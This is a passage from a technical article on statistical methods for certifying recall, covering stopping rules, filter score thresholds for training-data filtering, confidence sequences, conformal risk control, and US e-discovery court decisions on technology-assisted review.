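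In their example, all N documents in a collection are relevant and the recall target is one half. The evaluator draws a random sample of an even number n of documents, and the review stops as soon as it has found n/2 of the sampled documents.

In the order in which the review finds them, the n sampled documents divide the other N − n into n + 1 gaps, counting those before the first sampled document and after the last. Because the sample is random, every gap has the same average length, (N − n) / (n + 1). When the review stops, it has passed n/2 sampled documents and n/2 gaps, so on average it has found

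n/2 + (n/2) × (N − n) / (n + 1) = (n/2) × (N + 1) / (n + 1)

documents. Dividing by N gives the expected recall:

(1/2) × (n / (n + 1)) × ((N + 1) / N)

This is below one half whenever the sample is smaller than the collection. For a large collection, it is 45.5% with a sample of 10 and 49.5% with a sample of 100. The shortfall arises because the recall measured on the sample jumps each time the review finds a sampled document and stays level until it finds the next one, and the rule always stops immediately after a jump.

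The same argument works for a real collection if N counts only the relevant documents. If the goal is 95% recall and the sample has 20 target documents, the review stops when it has found 19 of them. True recall averages 19/21, or 90.5%, and is below 95% in 74% of reviews. With 100 target documents, the average rises to 94.1%, but 62% of reviews still fall short. A larger sample almost removes the bias in the average, but stopping as soon as recall on the sample reaches 95% still leaves no margin for sampling error.

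A developer who repeatedly retrains a filter faces the same problem. Bagdouri, Webber and colleagues (2013), in *Towards Minimizing the Annotation Cost of Certified Text Classification*, describe the common practice of adding training data until a classifier first reaches its target score on a test set. The measured score fluctuates around the true value from one version to the next, so training is more likely to end on an overestimate than on an underestimate. A confidence interval from the same test set would also be biased. They note that some products make it easy to stop this way by plotting the test score during training. The same group had reported the bias earlier in *Sequential testing in classifier evaluation yields biased estimates of effectiveness* (2013). They recommend using any method to decide when the classifier is finished, and only then drawing the sample that certifies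 it.

### Testing until a sample is clean

Many review teams work until a heuristic rule suggests they are done, then draw a new sample from the unread documents. If the sample contains no relevant documents, they stop. Otherwise they add it to the training data, resume the review, and test again later. Each test, taken alone, is an accept-on-zero test, the kind that requires 59,300 clean documents to rule out 20,000 misses in the invented corpus.

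Suppose that a review should fail, but has a 20% chance of producing a clean sample. The chance that five independent samples all contain a relevant document is 0.8⁵, or 33%, so the review passes within five tries 67% of the time. Even a test that a bad review has only a 5% chance of passing becomes much weaker with repetition:

| Samples allowed | Chance of passing if each sample has a 5% chance of being clean | If each has a 20% chance |
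|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20% |
| 2 | 10% | 36% |
| 3 | 14% | 49% |
| 5 | 23% | 67% |
| 10 | 40% | 89% |

A 20% chance is realistic for the sample sizes that litigants use. If about 1 in 1,500 unread documents is relevant, a sample of 2,395 has a 20% chance of containing no relevant documents. At that rate, the invented kept pile would contain about 266,000 misses.

The table assumes that the review doesn't improve between tests. In practice, the team finds more relevant documents each time it resumes reviewing. If the review improves but remains inadequate, later samples are more likely to be clean, so the review's overall chance of passing is higher than the table shows.

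Teams repeat the test partly because it often fails good reviews, as the 59,300-document test often fails good filters. *Confirming Recall Adequacy With Unbiased Multi-Stage Acceptance Testing* (Dimm, 2017) considers a sample large enough that a review with 70% recall passes only 2.5% of the time. By Dimm's formula, a review with 90% recall passes 29% of the time, and recall must be above 94% for a review to pass at least half the time. If a team can draw up to five samples and needs only one to pass, a review with 90% recall passes 82% of the time, but one with 70% recall passes 12% of the time. Dimm adds that a single borderline document can reverse the result, so a reviewer can spare the team another round by calling that document irrelevant.

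A developer who expects to need several attempts is better off planning one larger test. In the invented corpus, if the developer can try up to three samples of 59,300 documents each, a filter with 99% recall passes 91% of the time and a filter with 20,000 misses passes 14% of the time. Under the earlier plan of 153,500 documents with three misses allowed, the first filter passes 93% of the time and the second 5%. An outsider can't tell which procedure produced a passing result unless the developer also discloses the samples that failed.

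## Stopping rules and score thresholds that carry a guarantee

A review team can avoid sequential bias by deciding in advance how many of the sampled relevant documents the review must reach before it stops. Lewis and colleagues calculated the number required for a given recall target and confidence level. The same arithmetic can set the score threshold of a training-data filter. Guaranteeing 95% recall at 95% confidence takes only 59 randomly sampled target documents, but finding them takes most of the effort.

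### Recall as a quantile

Each relevant document has a rank, which is its place in the order in which a full review would read the collection. A review that stops early finds only the relevant documents ranked at or before its stopping point. To reach a recall target t, it must therefore continue to the t-quantile of the relevant documents' ranks. For 80% recall, this is the 0.8-quantile, the rank by which the review has found 80% of the relevant documents.

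Nobody knows this rank during a review, but the ranks of a random sample of relevant documents provide evidence about it. In an example from Lewis and colleagues with ten sampled documents, the review reaches 80% recall at rank 19,072. The eighth sampled document is at rank 18,307 and the ninth is at rank 22,151. A team that stopped after finding eight of the ten would stop 765 documents too early.

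A standard formula puts the 0.8-quantile a fifth of the way from the eighth document to the ninth, at rank 19,076, so a stopping rule that uses it would continue to the ninth document. This rule never requires finding more than one sampled document beyond what the naive rule requires. However, it has no confidence level, so a developer couldn't use it to see how much more certainty a sample of 1,000 gives than a sample of 10.

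### The quantile binomial confidence bound rule

Lewis and colleagues' second rule does have a confidence level. Suppose the sample contains r relevant documents, the recall target is t, and the permitted error probability is α. The review stops when it reaches the j-th sampled document, where j is the smallest whole number for which

sum over k from 0 to j − 1 of C(r, k) × t^k × (1 − t)^(r − k) ≥ 1 − α

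C(r, k) is the number of ways to choose k documents from r. Each sampled document lies before the t-quantile with probability about t, so the sum is the probability that fewer than j of them do. In that case, the j-th sampled document lies at or beyond the t-quantile, and a review that stops at that document has a recall of at least t.

If the review must find every sampled document, the condition simplifies to t^r ≤ α. For 80% recall at 95% confidence, 13 documents are just too few, because 0.8^13 is 5.5%. With 14 the figure is 4.4%. Larger samples allow the review to leave some of the sampled documents unfound:

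| Sampled relevant documents | Must find | May leave unfound | Average recall at the stop | 95% upper bound on recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 0 | 93% | 100% |
| 22 | 21 | 1 | 91% | 99.8% |
| 30 | 28 | 2 | 90% | 98.8% |
| 50 | 45 | 5 | 88% | 96.0% |
| 158 | 135 | 23 | 85% | 89.8% |
| 457 | 380 | 77 | 83% | 86.0% |

The average recall is j / (r + 1), by the same argument about gaps between sampled documents that explains sequential bias.

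The rule guarantees that, for at least 95% of samples, recall is 80% or more when the review stops. This holds for any classifier, even if the team also uses keyword searches or adds documents from other sources. But the sample must be random, its labels must be correct, and the review team shouldn't know which documents are in it. The rule counts a relevant document as found once someone has read it, even if the reviewer wrongly rejects it.

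### Why a larger sample can save reading

A larger sample lets the review stop sooner, but the guarantee is the same 80% in every row of the table. With 14 sampled documents, the review has to continue until it has found all of them, including any odd one that the classifier ranks near the bottom. With 457, it can stop while up to 77 are still unfound.

A larger sample improves the rule only at certain sizes. A sample of 22 is the smallest that allows one unfound document. Samples of 23 to 29 still allow only one, so each increase requires more labelling and makes the review run longer. At 30 the rule allows a second unfound document, and the pattern repeats.

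Lewis and colleagues measured the effect on reviewers' workload by simulating reviews of about 161,000 Reuters news articles. They used nine categories that covered three levels of prevalence and three of difficulty. For each category and sample size, they drew 100 random samples and applied the rule with a target of 80% recall at 95% confidence. The workload included every article read for the sample or the review, and an article read for both counted twice.

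In most categories, the smallest possible sample risked a very long review. For one common but difficult category, the worst of the 100 runs with 14 sampled documents required reading 759 of the 805 batches, and 152,324 articles in total. A sample of 129 required the least reading in the worst case. In another category, the worst case with 14 sampled documents required 14 times as much reading as with 30. For two of the common categories, a larger sample also lowered the median amount of reading.

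The exception was a category of stories about Algeria. Only 0.24% of the articles belonged to it, so finding each document for the sample meant reading about 410 irrelevant articles. The stories were also easy to rank, and the review found all of them within 6,400 articles. Overshooting the target could therefore add very little reading, and a sample of 14 documents required the least reading overall.

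Misses in a training corpus are much rarer than stories about Algeria, and probably harder to rank. In the kept pile of the invented corpus, an evaluator would have to label about 277,000 random documents to find 14 misses. A review could then stop with a guarantee that it had found 80% of the misses. To guarantee that it had found 95% of them, the evaluator would need 59 misses and almost 1.2 million labels.

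### The ten-document target rule

Cormack and Grossman had already proposed a rule of this kind in 2016. In their target rule, someone reads random documents until they have found ten relevant ones. The review is not told which documents these are, and it stops once it has found all ten. Cormack and Grossman calculated that this achieves 70% recall with 95% confidence.

The target rule is the quantile rule with r = j = 10. Solving t^10 = 0.05 gives t = 0.741, so the rule guarantees slightly more than 74% recall. Nine documents would be enough for 70%. Of the earlier certification rules that Lewis and colleagues examined, only the target rule was statistically valid.

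The method has the weaknesses of any very small sample. The team can't choose a different recall target, and the review often runs well past 74% recall. If one of the ten documents was mislabelled as relevant, a good classifier will rank it low, and the reviewers may have to read most of the collection before they reach it.

### Setting a filter's score threshold

Lewis and colleagues point out that their rules also apply to a fixed ranking, such as the one a text classifier produces. For a filter, the developer ranks the documents in the corpus from highest score to lowest, and the score at the stopping point becomes the threshold.

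The developer first finishes training the classifier. An evaluator then labels random documents from the whole corpus until the sample contains 59 target documents, and the developer sets the threshold at the lowest score among them. The filter's recall is below 95% only if all 59 come from the highest-scoring 95% of target documents, which has a probability of 0.95^59, or 4.8%.

With more target documents, the developer can use the second- or third-lowest score instead. The last column gives the number of random documents someone has to label when 1 in 1,000 is a target document.

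| Guaranteed recall, at 95% confidence | Sampled target documents | Threshold | Average recall | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59 | Lowest score | 98.3% | 59,000 |
| 95% | 93 | Second-lowest | 97.9% | 93,000 |
| 95% | 124 | Third-lowest | 97.6% | 124,000 |
| 99% | 299 | Lowest score | 99.7% | 299,000 |
| 99% | 473 | Second-lowest | 99.6% | 473,000 |

A test of a finished filter also needs 59 target documents, and the filter fails if it misses any of them. Here the developer instead sets the threshold so that the filter catches all 59. Labels used to choose a filter normally can't also certify it, but they can here because the calculation accounts for the choice. This holds only if the developer fixes the sample size and the threshold's rank among the scores before seeing any of them. Switching to the second-lowest of the 59 scores after seeing the lowest would void the guarantee.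 *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026), a paper from another field, cites a version of this rule called the Neyman–Pearson umbrella algorithm, which also picks a threshold from the ordered scores of one class.

The guarantee doesn't limit how much harmless text the filter will remove. Suppose the classifier gives 3% of the target documents the same scores as ordinary web pages. A sample of 59 target documents has an 83% chance of including at least one of these. The threshold then drops to the score of an ordinary page, and the filter might remove half of the corpus. A sample of 1,000 target documents would usually avoid this, because the rule would let 38 of them fall below the threshold and only about 30 would have such low scores. But at a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, finding 1,000 target documents takes about a million labels.

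A blocklist in front of the classifier causes a related problem, because no threshold can remove a document that the classifier never scores. The evaluator has to treat any sampled target document that the blocklist missed as scoring below every threshold. If a blocklist catches 98% of the target material, there is only a 30% chance that all 59 sampled documents reach the classifier. Otherwise, the sample can't support a guarantee of 95% at any threshold.

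The rule is also very sensitive to false alarms in the labels. If a labeller wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless documents, the 59,000 labels will include about 59 false target documents as well as the 59 real ones. If the false ones have typical scores for harmless text, the lowest-scoring one will on average be in the bottom 2%, and the filter will remove about 98% of the corpus. A developer would notice that, but missed target documents are harder to spot. If the labeller overlooks the ones that are hardest to recognise, they won't be in the sample, and the threshold will be too high.

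Developers can also choose from a short list of thresholds fixed in advance. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show how to test such a list on one shared sample without dividing the permitted error among the thresholds. The evaluator starts with the threshold that removes the most text and moves to ones that remove less until one fails. The developer then uses the last one that passed. An inadequate threshold can be certified only if the first inadequate one on the list passes its test, which has a probability of at most 5%.

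### Rules that change which documents people read

The quantile rules need a separate random sample that contributes little to the review. Some other methods build random sampling into the review, so that the same labels can both train the classifier and estimate recall. Yang and colleagues warn that these methods make active learning less effective at finding relevant documents. The methods also don't work with commercial review software whose selection method the user can't change, though a filter developer would probably write its own software.

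Cormack and Grossman (2016), in *Scalability of Continuous Active Learning for Reliable High-Recall Text Classification*, introduced one of these methods, S-CAL. It works like ordinary continuous active learning, except that once the batches are large, reviewers read only a random part of each one. A patent, *Systems and methods for a scalable continuous active learning approach*, gives the running estimate of the number of relevant documents:

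new estimate = old estimate + r × B / b

Here B is the size of the batch, b is the number of documents read from it, and r is the number of those that are relevant. If reviewers read 50 documents from a batch of 1,000 and find 10 relevant, the estimate rises by 200. Once the batches have covered all the documents available for training, the method multiplies the estimate by a correction factor, for which the patent suggests 1.05. It then finds the first batch at which the running estimate reached the desired share of the corrected total, and uses that batch to set the score threshold.

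The amount of reading grows very slowly with the size of the collection. Running S-CAL on the invented kept pile, with at most 1,000 readings per batch, would take about 120,000 readings, and a pile ten times as large would need only about 24,000 more. But the last batches would be very large. If one held 36 million documents, each miss found in it would count as 36,000 misses. The S-CAL paper calls its estimate of recall calibrated, but the estimate has no lower confidence bound, and nothing ensures that 1.05 is the right correction for a new corpus.

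Li and Kanoulas (2020), in *When to Stop Reviewing in Technology-Assisted Reviews*, propose another method, AutoStop. It ranks the whole collection after each batch and draws the next documents at random, with probabilities proportional to

log(N / rank)

where N is the number of documents. They also tried sampling in proportion to the classifier's own probabilities, but it didn't perform well enough. To estimate the total, it weights the relevant documents that the reviewers find, as in importance sampling. The review stops when the number of relevant documents found, divided by the recall target, is at least the estimated total. A conservative version adds one standard error to the estimate first.

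These probabilities are fairly even in a very large collection. In the kept pile, about 5.6% of the draws would come from the top-ranked 1%. If that 1% held 18,000 of the 20,000 misses, spread evenly, reviewers would find about one miss per 3,900 readings, which is five times the yield of random reading but still low. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) also notes that memory limits force users to divide larger collections into parts and run AutoStop on each part separately.

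Li and Kanoulas prove that their estimate of the total is right on average. This doesn't guarantee recall when the review stops, because checking a new estimate after every batch causes sequential bias. Adding a standard error to the estimate helps, but even in a single check, a normally distributed estimate would be too low by more than one standard error 16% of the time. *Stopping Methods for Technology Assisted Reviews based on Point Processes* (2023) adds that such estimators depend on sampling probabilities that suit where the relevant documents are.

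Bin-Hezam and Stevenson compared S-CAL, AutoStop, the target rule and the quantile rule with their own learned method, GRLStop, on up to six collections. For most recall targets and collections, some other method reached higher recall than any of these four for the same amount of reading. GRLStop was almost always among the efficient methods. But the comparison used average recall and average amount of reading, so it did not measure how reliably each rule reached the target. A developer who needs a certificate would have reason to prefer the quantile rule even if it requires more reading.

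### A hypergeometric test on the unread documents

*Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews* (Callaghan and Müller-Hansen, 2020) describes a procedure in which reviewers first use active learning to find as many relevant documents as they can. They then read the remaining documents in random order and test whether recall could still be below the target.

Let A be the number of relevant documents found before the switch, F the number found in total so far, and t the recall target. If recall is still below t, the number of relevant documents that were unread at the switch must have been at least

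K = F / t − A + 1, rounded down

The hypergeometric distribution gives the probability that the reviewers would have found no more relevant documents than they did if there had been K. The review stops when this probability drops below 5%.

The test can require a lot of reading when relevant documents are scarce. One of their datasets held 5,999 computer science papers, 47 of them relevant. When the reviewers had found 45, recall was already above 95%, but they still had to rule out three or more relevant papers among the 5,029 that remained. They would have to read about 3,200 randomly chosen papers to do so, even if none were relevant. For the invented corpus, if the 380,000 removed target documents count as already found, the test is the familiar one that needs 59,300 clean documents from the kept pile.

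If the team fixes the size of the random sample in advance and tests once, it gets a high-probability guarantee that doesn't depend on the classifier's quality. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen instead repeat the test after every document, and acknowledge that they didn't formally address multiple testing. In a simulation of a million random samples across six scenarios, the rate of stopping too early was within 0.2 percentage points of the intended 5%. In simulated reviews of 21 real datasets, their method missed the 95% recall target in 3.29% of runs, compared with 39% for stopping after 50 irrelevant documents in a row. These results are reassuring for collections of up to about 9,000 documents, but they don't prove that the guarantee holds under repeated testing.

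A second version skips the random reading and treats the documents that the classifier most recently chose as if they were a random sample. It missed the target in 0.95% of the runs and saved slightly more work. It assumes that documents the classifier chooses are at least as likely to be relevant as the ones it leaves. This is reasonable for most literature reviews, but it fails if the classifier ranks the remaining target documents below ordinary text. Buscar, later software from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, has an adjustable bias setting, but the institute has validated the software only at the setting that corresponds to the original test.

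### Checking at any time

An evaluator may want to check the results after every label and stop as soon as the evidence is good enough. Stopping this way invalidates an ordinary confidence bound but not a confidence sequence, which gives a new bound after each label and ensures that all the bounds are correct together with a chosen probability, such as 95%. Lewis, Gray and Noel (2023) introduced the idea to e-discovery in *Confidence Sequences for Evaluating One-Phase Technology-Assisted Review*.

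A test from the statistician Abraham Wald's work in the 1940s shows how this is possible. Suppose the evaluator wants to rule out 20,000 or more misses in the invented kept pile, an elusion of 1 in 19,800. The evaluator also picks the elusion that a good filter would have, say 1 in 99,000, which corresponds to 4,000 misses and 99% recall. Call the first q0 and the second q1. A running number starts at 1, and the evaluator multiplies it after every random document:

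- by (1 − q1) / (1 − q0) if the document is harmless, which raises the number very slightly
- by q1 / q0 if it is a miss, which divides the number by five

The filter passes if the number ever reaches 20. If there really are 20,000 or more misses, its expected value never rises above 1, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the evaluator continues.

If no misses turn up, the filter passes after about 74,100 documents, compared with 59,300 in the fixed test. Each miss adds about 39,800 documents. In return for the extra reading, the evaluator can continue after finding a miss, whereas the fixed test would have failed the filter. A filter with 99% recall would eventually pass, after about 124,000 labels on average. The fixed plan that allowed three misses needed 153,500 labels and failed such a filter 7% of the time. Running the same kind of test against every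 possible elusion value, instead of just one, produces a confidence sequence.

The guarantee holds with high probability, assuming random draws, correct labels and an unchanged filter. If the developer retrains the filter after a disappointing result, the running number has to start again at 1. Restarts increase the overall chance that a bad filter passes, unless the developer divides the permitted error among the attempts.

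### Conformal risk control

Some machine-learning methods that promise a limit on errors promise it only on average. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, describe a general way to choose a setting, such as a score threshold, so that the expected loss on the next example is at most α. For a filter, the examples are target documents and the loss is 1 if the filter misses the document and 0 otherwise. With n sampled target documents, their formula then allows any threshold for which

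(sampled target documents below the threshold + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

For an average recall of 95%, α is 0.05. The lowest score among 19 sampled target documents is enough, because 1/20 = 0.05. With 59 documents, the developer can use the third-lowest score. The quantile rule requires the lowest. The next table shows what the difference means for a single filter:

| Sampled target documents | Threshold | Average recall | Chance that recall is below 95% |
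|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | Lowest score (conformal) | 95% | 38% |
| 59 | Third-lowest score (conformal) | 95% | 43% |
| 59 | Lowest score (quantile rule) | 98.3% | 4.8% |

The average covers many repetitions of the whole procedure, each with a new sample and a new threshold. A developer who trains one model on one corpus gets one threshold, and its recall has about a two in five chance of falling short. Angelopoulos and colleagues' experiments show the same spread. When they limited the average share of missed tumour pixels in medical images to 10%, the mean over 1,000 random splits was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points, so close to half of the splits probably exceeded 10%. An average guarantee is therefore too weak for a recall certificate, which describes one filter on one corpus. It might suit a company that filters thousands of small datasets and cares about the total number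 of misses.

The method also requires a loss that never rises as the filter removes more documents. A loss based on recall meets this condition, since lowering the threshold never reduces the number of target documents caught. Precision can rise or fall as the threshold drops, and Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the guarantee can fail by almost any amount for measures that violate the condition.

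A related approach, Learn then Test, gives a high-probability guarantee. *IntroConformal* (2026) uses it to limit false claims by models that describe images. It picks the least strict threshold for which an upper confidence bound on the error is within the limit, with a correction for testing many thresholds. The bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which works for any loss between 0 and 1 but requires more samples than necessary when misses are rare. Even without the correction, certifying 95% recall this way would take about 600 sampled target documents with no misses, about ten times as many as the quantile rule needs.

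Conformal methods assume that the sampled documents and the later ones are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A random sample from a fixed corpus meets this condition, but a sample from last year's web crawl may not be exchangeable with documents from this year's. The quantile rule has the same limitation. *Conformal Thinking* (2026), which applies risk control to the reasoning of language models, notes that a shift between calibration and test data tends to break all such guarantees.

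## What courts have decided about recall

Courts do not require litigants to guarantee their recall. The US federal rules set no minimum, and judges in the cases below accepted estimates of 70% or more without asking for a confidence bound. The decisions are still relevant to training-data filters because litigants, like developers, usually run their own searches and measure their own recall. In a lawsuit, an opponent then examines the result, and these disputes have exposed several ways a recall figure can mislead.

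### The legal standard

In a US federal lawsuit, a lawyer who signs a response to a document request certifies that the response was made after a reasonable inquiry. The rules also limit the search to what is proportional to the case. To decide what is proportional, a judge considers how important the issues are, how much money is at stake, which side has the information, what resources each side has, how much the documents would help, and whether the burden of finding them outweighs the benefit.

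Magistrate Judge Andrew Peck applied this standard in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), the first published opinion to approve technology-assisted review. The case involved more than three million documents. Peck acknowledged that the technology was imperfect but wrote that the rules "do not require perfection", and he approved the process without setting a minimum recall. The *TAR Case Law Primer, Second Edition* (2023), from the legal institute The Sedona Conference, surveys decisions up to the end of 2022 and lists his reasons: the parties had agreed to use a classifier, the alternatives were worse and more expensive, and the defendant had offered to show the plaintiffs how it trained the software.

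Some later courts have held that a reasonable inquiry includes checking the results. In *City of Rockford v. Mallinckrodt* (2018), a case about drug prices, the defendants refused to sample the documents their keyword search had not retrieved. The judge saw no reason to exempt keyword searches from a check that was already part of technology-assisted review. He ordered a random sample at 95% confidence with a margin of error of 2 percentage points, noting that the main defendant was a large company and had offered no evidence that the check would be expensive. But the duty varies. In a 2014 case against the city of Los Angeles, the court told the plaintiffs they would have to pay half the cost if they insisted on such a check.

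### How much recall is enough

In *Global Aerospace v. Landow Aviation* (2012), a Virginia state case over collapsed aircraft hangars, the defendants promised that a classifier would find at least 75% of the relevant documents. The judge let them use it over the other parties' objections.

In *Lawson v. Spirit AeroSystems* (2020), the court eventually made a plaintiff who kept asking for higher recall pay most of the cost of the document review, because it found the review out of proportion to the case. The company's first review reached an estimated recall of 68.5%. The plaintiff wanted 75% to 85%, and the company agreed to aim for 80% and stopped at about 85%. He then asked the company to finish checking 1,850 documents that a first reviewer had marked as potentially responsive. The court refused because it considered this a demand for 100% recall. By then the review had cost $600,000,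 and only 3.3% of the 322,000 documents had turned out to be responsive, which works out to about $56 per responsive document.

The next table shows how many documents a filter with the same recall would miss in the invented corpus, which has 400,000 target documents.

| Case | Recall figure | Equivalent misses |
|---|---|---|
| *Global Aerospace* | At least 75%, promised by the defendants | Up to 100,000 |
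| *Domestic Airline Travel* (2018) | At least 75%, required by the parties' agreement | Up to 100,000 |
| *Broiler Chicken* (2018) | 70% to 80%, described as consistent with an adequate review | 80,000 to 120,000 |
| *Lawson* | About 85%, estimated | 60,000 |
| *Diisocyanates* (2022) | 74% to 89%, estimated | 44,000 to 104,000 |

None of these numbers is a legal threshold. In a 2022 case in South Dakota, the court decided without any recall estimate that further review would be disproportionate, partly because so few of the last 2,000 documents were relevant. Courts can tolerate misses on this scale because relevant documents in a lawsuit often repeat one another, and because a judge can order a further search if something important seems to be missing. A developer can't remove a document from a model after training, so developers who cite litigation practice to support a recall of 75% or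 80% would be relying on a standard designed for a different risk.

### Blind samples from every pile

The figures in the table also aren't comparable, because the parties measured recall in different ways. The most detailed method comes from Gilbert's order in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018), a price-fixing case against chicken producers. Maura Grossman signed it as special master, an expert whom a court appoints to manage part of a case. When a party believes that it has found substantially all the responsive documents, it must do the following:

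1. Divide the collection into documents that reviewers accepted, documents that reviewers rejected, and documents that nobody read because of the classifier's ranking.
2. Draw 500 random documents from the accepted pile, 500 from the rejected pile and 2,000 from the unread pile.
3. Mix the 3,000 documents and remove any sign of where they came from or how anyone labelled them before.
4. Have a lawyer who knows the case label them all.
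5. Estimate recall from all three piles, scaling each count up to the size of its pile.
6. Give the other side and the special master a table of the new labels, the recall estimate, and a copy of each missed document that isn't legally privileged.

A party that reviewed everything by hand must pass a similar test, with 2,500 documents from the rejected pile. Human reviewers get no exemption.

Under the order, a recall of 70% to 80% is consistent with an adequate review, but a figure above or below that range doesn't settle whether the review was adequate. The parties must also look at what the missed documents contain. If the samples suggest that many important, non-duplicative documents remain, the reviewing party has to continue its review and usually test again, which carries the risks of repeated sampling described earlier.

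Blind labelling and samples from every pile would improve most tests of training-data filters, but these samples, like others borrowed from litigation, are far too small to measure recall for a rare target. In the invented corpus, a random sample of 2,000 kept documents contains no misses about nine times out of ten, and the formula then gives a recall of 100%. A single miss in the sample counts as 198,000 misses and lowers the estimate to about 66%. A filter that catches only half of the target material would score 100% in more than a third of such audits. The order does not require a margin of error, so a reader who saw only the recall estimate would not know how unreliable it was.

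### Two validation plans, both rejected

The two sides in *In re Diisocyanates Antitrust Litigation* (Francis, 2021) proposed competing tests, and the special master, retired magistrate judge James Francis, accepted neither. The plaintiffs accused makers of chemicals for polyurethane foam of conspiring to raise prices. The defendants had collected more than 10 million documents.

The defendants planned to discard documents that matched none of their search terms, estimate from a random sample how many responsive documents were left, and use continuous active learning until they had found 70% of that number. They would then check the result with an elusion test. In Francis's example, the estimate from the first sample is 3,000 responsive documents, so the review pauses at 2,100. The estimate from the elusion test is that another 1,500 remain unread. Estimated recall is therefore 2,100 / 3,600,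 or 58%, and the review has to resume.

Under the plaintiffs' plan, each defendant would keep reviewing documents until the last two batches were at most 5% to 10% responsive and contained nothing that was new or more than marginally relevant. A blind test like the one in the chicken case would then cover 5,000 documents, including 1,500 that the search terms had excluded.

Francis found the defendants' plan unreasonable because it measured recall only for the documents left after the search terms were applied, and because it ignored the last batches. A recall estimate indicates how many relevant documents remain, but the last batches give some idea of what those documents contain. Stopping makes sense if those batches are full of invoices that barely matter, but not if they still contain important evidence.

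He also refused to impose the plaintiffs' plan. A fixed cut-off would be arbitrary, because a batch could be more than 10% responsive and consist entirely of unimportant invoices. Requiring the defendants to count their own reviewers' mistakes went beyond what courts had generally demanded. He suggested that the target could instead be raised from 70% to perhaps 72% or 75%.

An adjustment of a few points is unlikely to be enough. In the Irish insurance documents described earlier, the elusion test gave results as much as 36 points higher than the fuller test. ACEDS attributes such differences partly to changes in the reviewers' instructions and to staff turnover during a long review, which wouldn't affect every case equally. Nobody can tell how large an adjustment a particular review needs without sampling both the documents reviewers accepted and those they rejected.

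The defendants went ahead with a revised process, and by October 2022 their estimated recall ranged from 74% to 89%. eDiscovery Today's *Special Master Recommends that Defendants Ordered to Resume TAR Process* (2022) reports that Francis considered this reasonable but still recommended that three of them resume reviewing. Presumably they were to continue until the last two batches were no more than 10% responsive. One defendant had stopped when 15% of the documents in its last batches were responsive, and another at 19%. Francis reasoned that evidence of a conspiracy is often made up of many small pieces, so even documents that weren't entirely new could be worth finding.

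A filter developer can make a similar check by reading kept documents that scored just below the threshold. If 15% of them are target material, the developer could probably catch much more of it by lowering the threshold, whatever the recall estimate is. A low share would be less informative, because the filter can also miss documents that score far below the threshold.

### What the search terms leave out

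Grossman, who was the plaintiffs' expert in the diisocyanates case, used a simple example to explain why measuring recall after a keyword search is misleading. Suppose a party collects a million documents, of which 100,000 are responsive. Its search terms discard 600,000 documents, including 30,000 responsive ones. The classifier then finds 49,000 of the 70,000 that are left:

| Stage | Responsive documents at the start | Found | Recall |
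|---|---|---|---|
| Search terms | 100,000 | 70,000 | 70% |
| Classifier | 70,000 | 49,000 | 70% |
| Both stages | 100,000 | 49,000 | 49% |

The party could report 70% recall after producing less than half of the responsive documents.

Gilbert's order does not rule out this problem, because it defines the collection as the documents that remain after keywords and other exclusions, and assumes that the parties have already established that this collection is adequate. To help them do so, the order has them negotiate the search terms and lets the requesting side propose a few people whose email should go to the classifier without a keyword search.

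Courts disagree about whether a party may narrow a collection with keywords before running a classifier. In a 2013 case about Biomet's hip implants, keywords had reduced the collection from 19.5 million documents to 3.9 million. The judge accepted that a classifier might find more in the full collection, but he allowed the keyword step because testing this would have cost at least a million dollars. In *FCA v. Cummins* (2017), another court preferred to run the classifier first. In a 2022 case about breast implants, a third court refused to let the defendants start with keywords, partly because they hadn't shown that the alternative would be too burdensome. The Sedona Conference's survey finds a growing trend towards allowing parties to use keywords first.

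In the diisocyanates dispute, the defendants' search terms matched 29% to 55% of the documents, depending on the company, and the plaintiffs' terms matched 67% to 87%. These percentages don't show how many responsive documents the terms missed. The defendants had tested their terms on documents they had already produced for a government investigation, but Francis wrote that results from documents already selected as responsive don't generalise to the whole collection. O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist test had a similar flaw, because it drew its web documents from those the blocklist had already flagged.

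He also gave an example of what narrow terms can miss. The defendants wanted the phrase "in person" to count only if the document also named a competitor, but an employee arranging an illegal meeting might well write that he was meeting Joe in person without naming Joe's company. A blocklist of technical terms can likewise miss descriptions in everyday language.

Recall for a training pipeline is measured against a slightly different collection than recall in a lawsuit. A document that a quality filter discards can't be a miss, because the model never trains on it. Misses include any target documents that a blocklist lets through unclassified.

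### Errors that opponents found

In *In re Domestic Airline Travel Antitrust Litigation* (2018), a defendant reported a recall of 85% and a precision of 58% one business day before its deadline for producing documents. The parties' agreement also required it to share the results of its validation sample. The plaintiffs recalculated the figures from those results and got a recall of 97.4% and a precision of 16.7%. At that precision, the production contained about five irrelevant documents for every relevant one, whereas the reported precision implied fewer than one.

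The defendant admitted the error. It had given the plaintiffs millions of irrelevant documents, though it hadn't hidden anything relevant, and the court extended the schedule because the plaintiffs' 70 lawyers couldn't finish reading in time. For a safety filter, this error would have been harmless or even welcome, because the true recall was higher than reported. If the true recall had been lower than reported, the error would have been just as hard to detect from the summary figures alone.

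An opponent can also find missed documents by searching. In *Deal Genius, LLC v. O2COOL, LLC* (Favro, 2023), a patent case, Deal Genius ran a keyword search on its employees' email and produced 54 documents. It then sampled 2,397 of the more than 590,000 remaining documents and found two relevant ones, an elusion of 0.08%. O2COOL proposed a search that combined words for the product with the names of two people. This returned 28 more documents, all relevant.

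The special master, Philip Favro, thought the elusion test might be unreliable because its sample included none of the 28, but a random sample of that size would miss all 28 about 89% of the time. The two documents it did find were already a sign that many more remained. From them, Favro estimated that there were about 530 in the leftover pile, which by then held 662,502 documents. An exact 95% interval for that estimate is about 70 to 2,000.

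Treating 0.08% as a good result would have been a mistake. Favro gave 2% as an example of an elusion benchmark that parties might agree on, but warned that a low rate can mislead when relevant documents are rare. In this case, a 2% benchmark would have left more than 13,000 relevant documents behind. In the invented corpus, it would allow 7.9 million misses, almost 20 times the number of target documents in the corpus.

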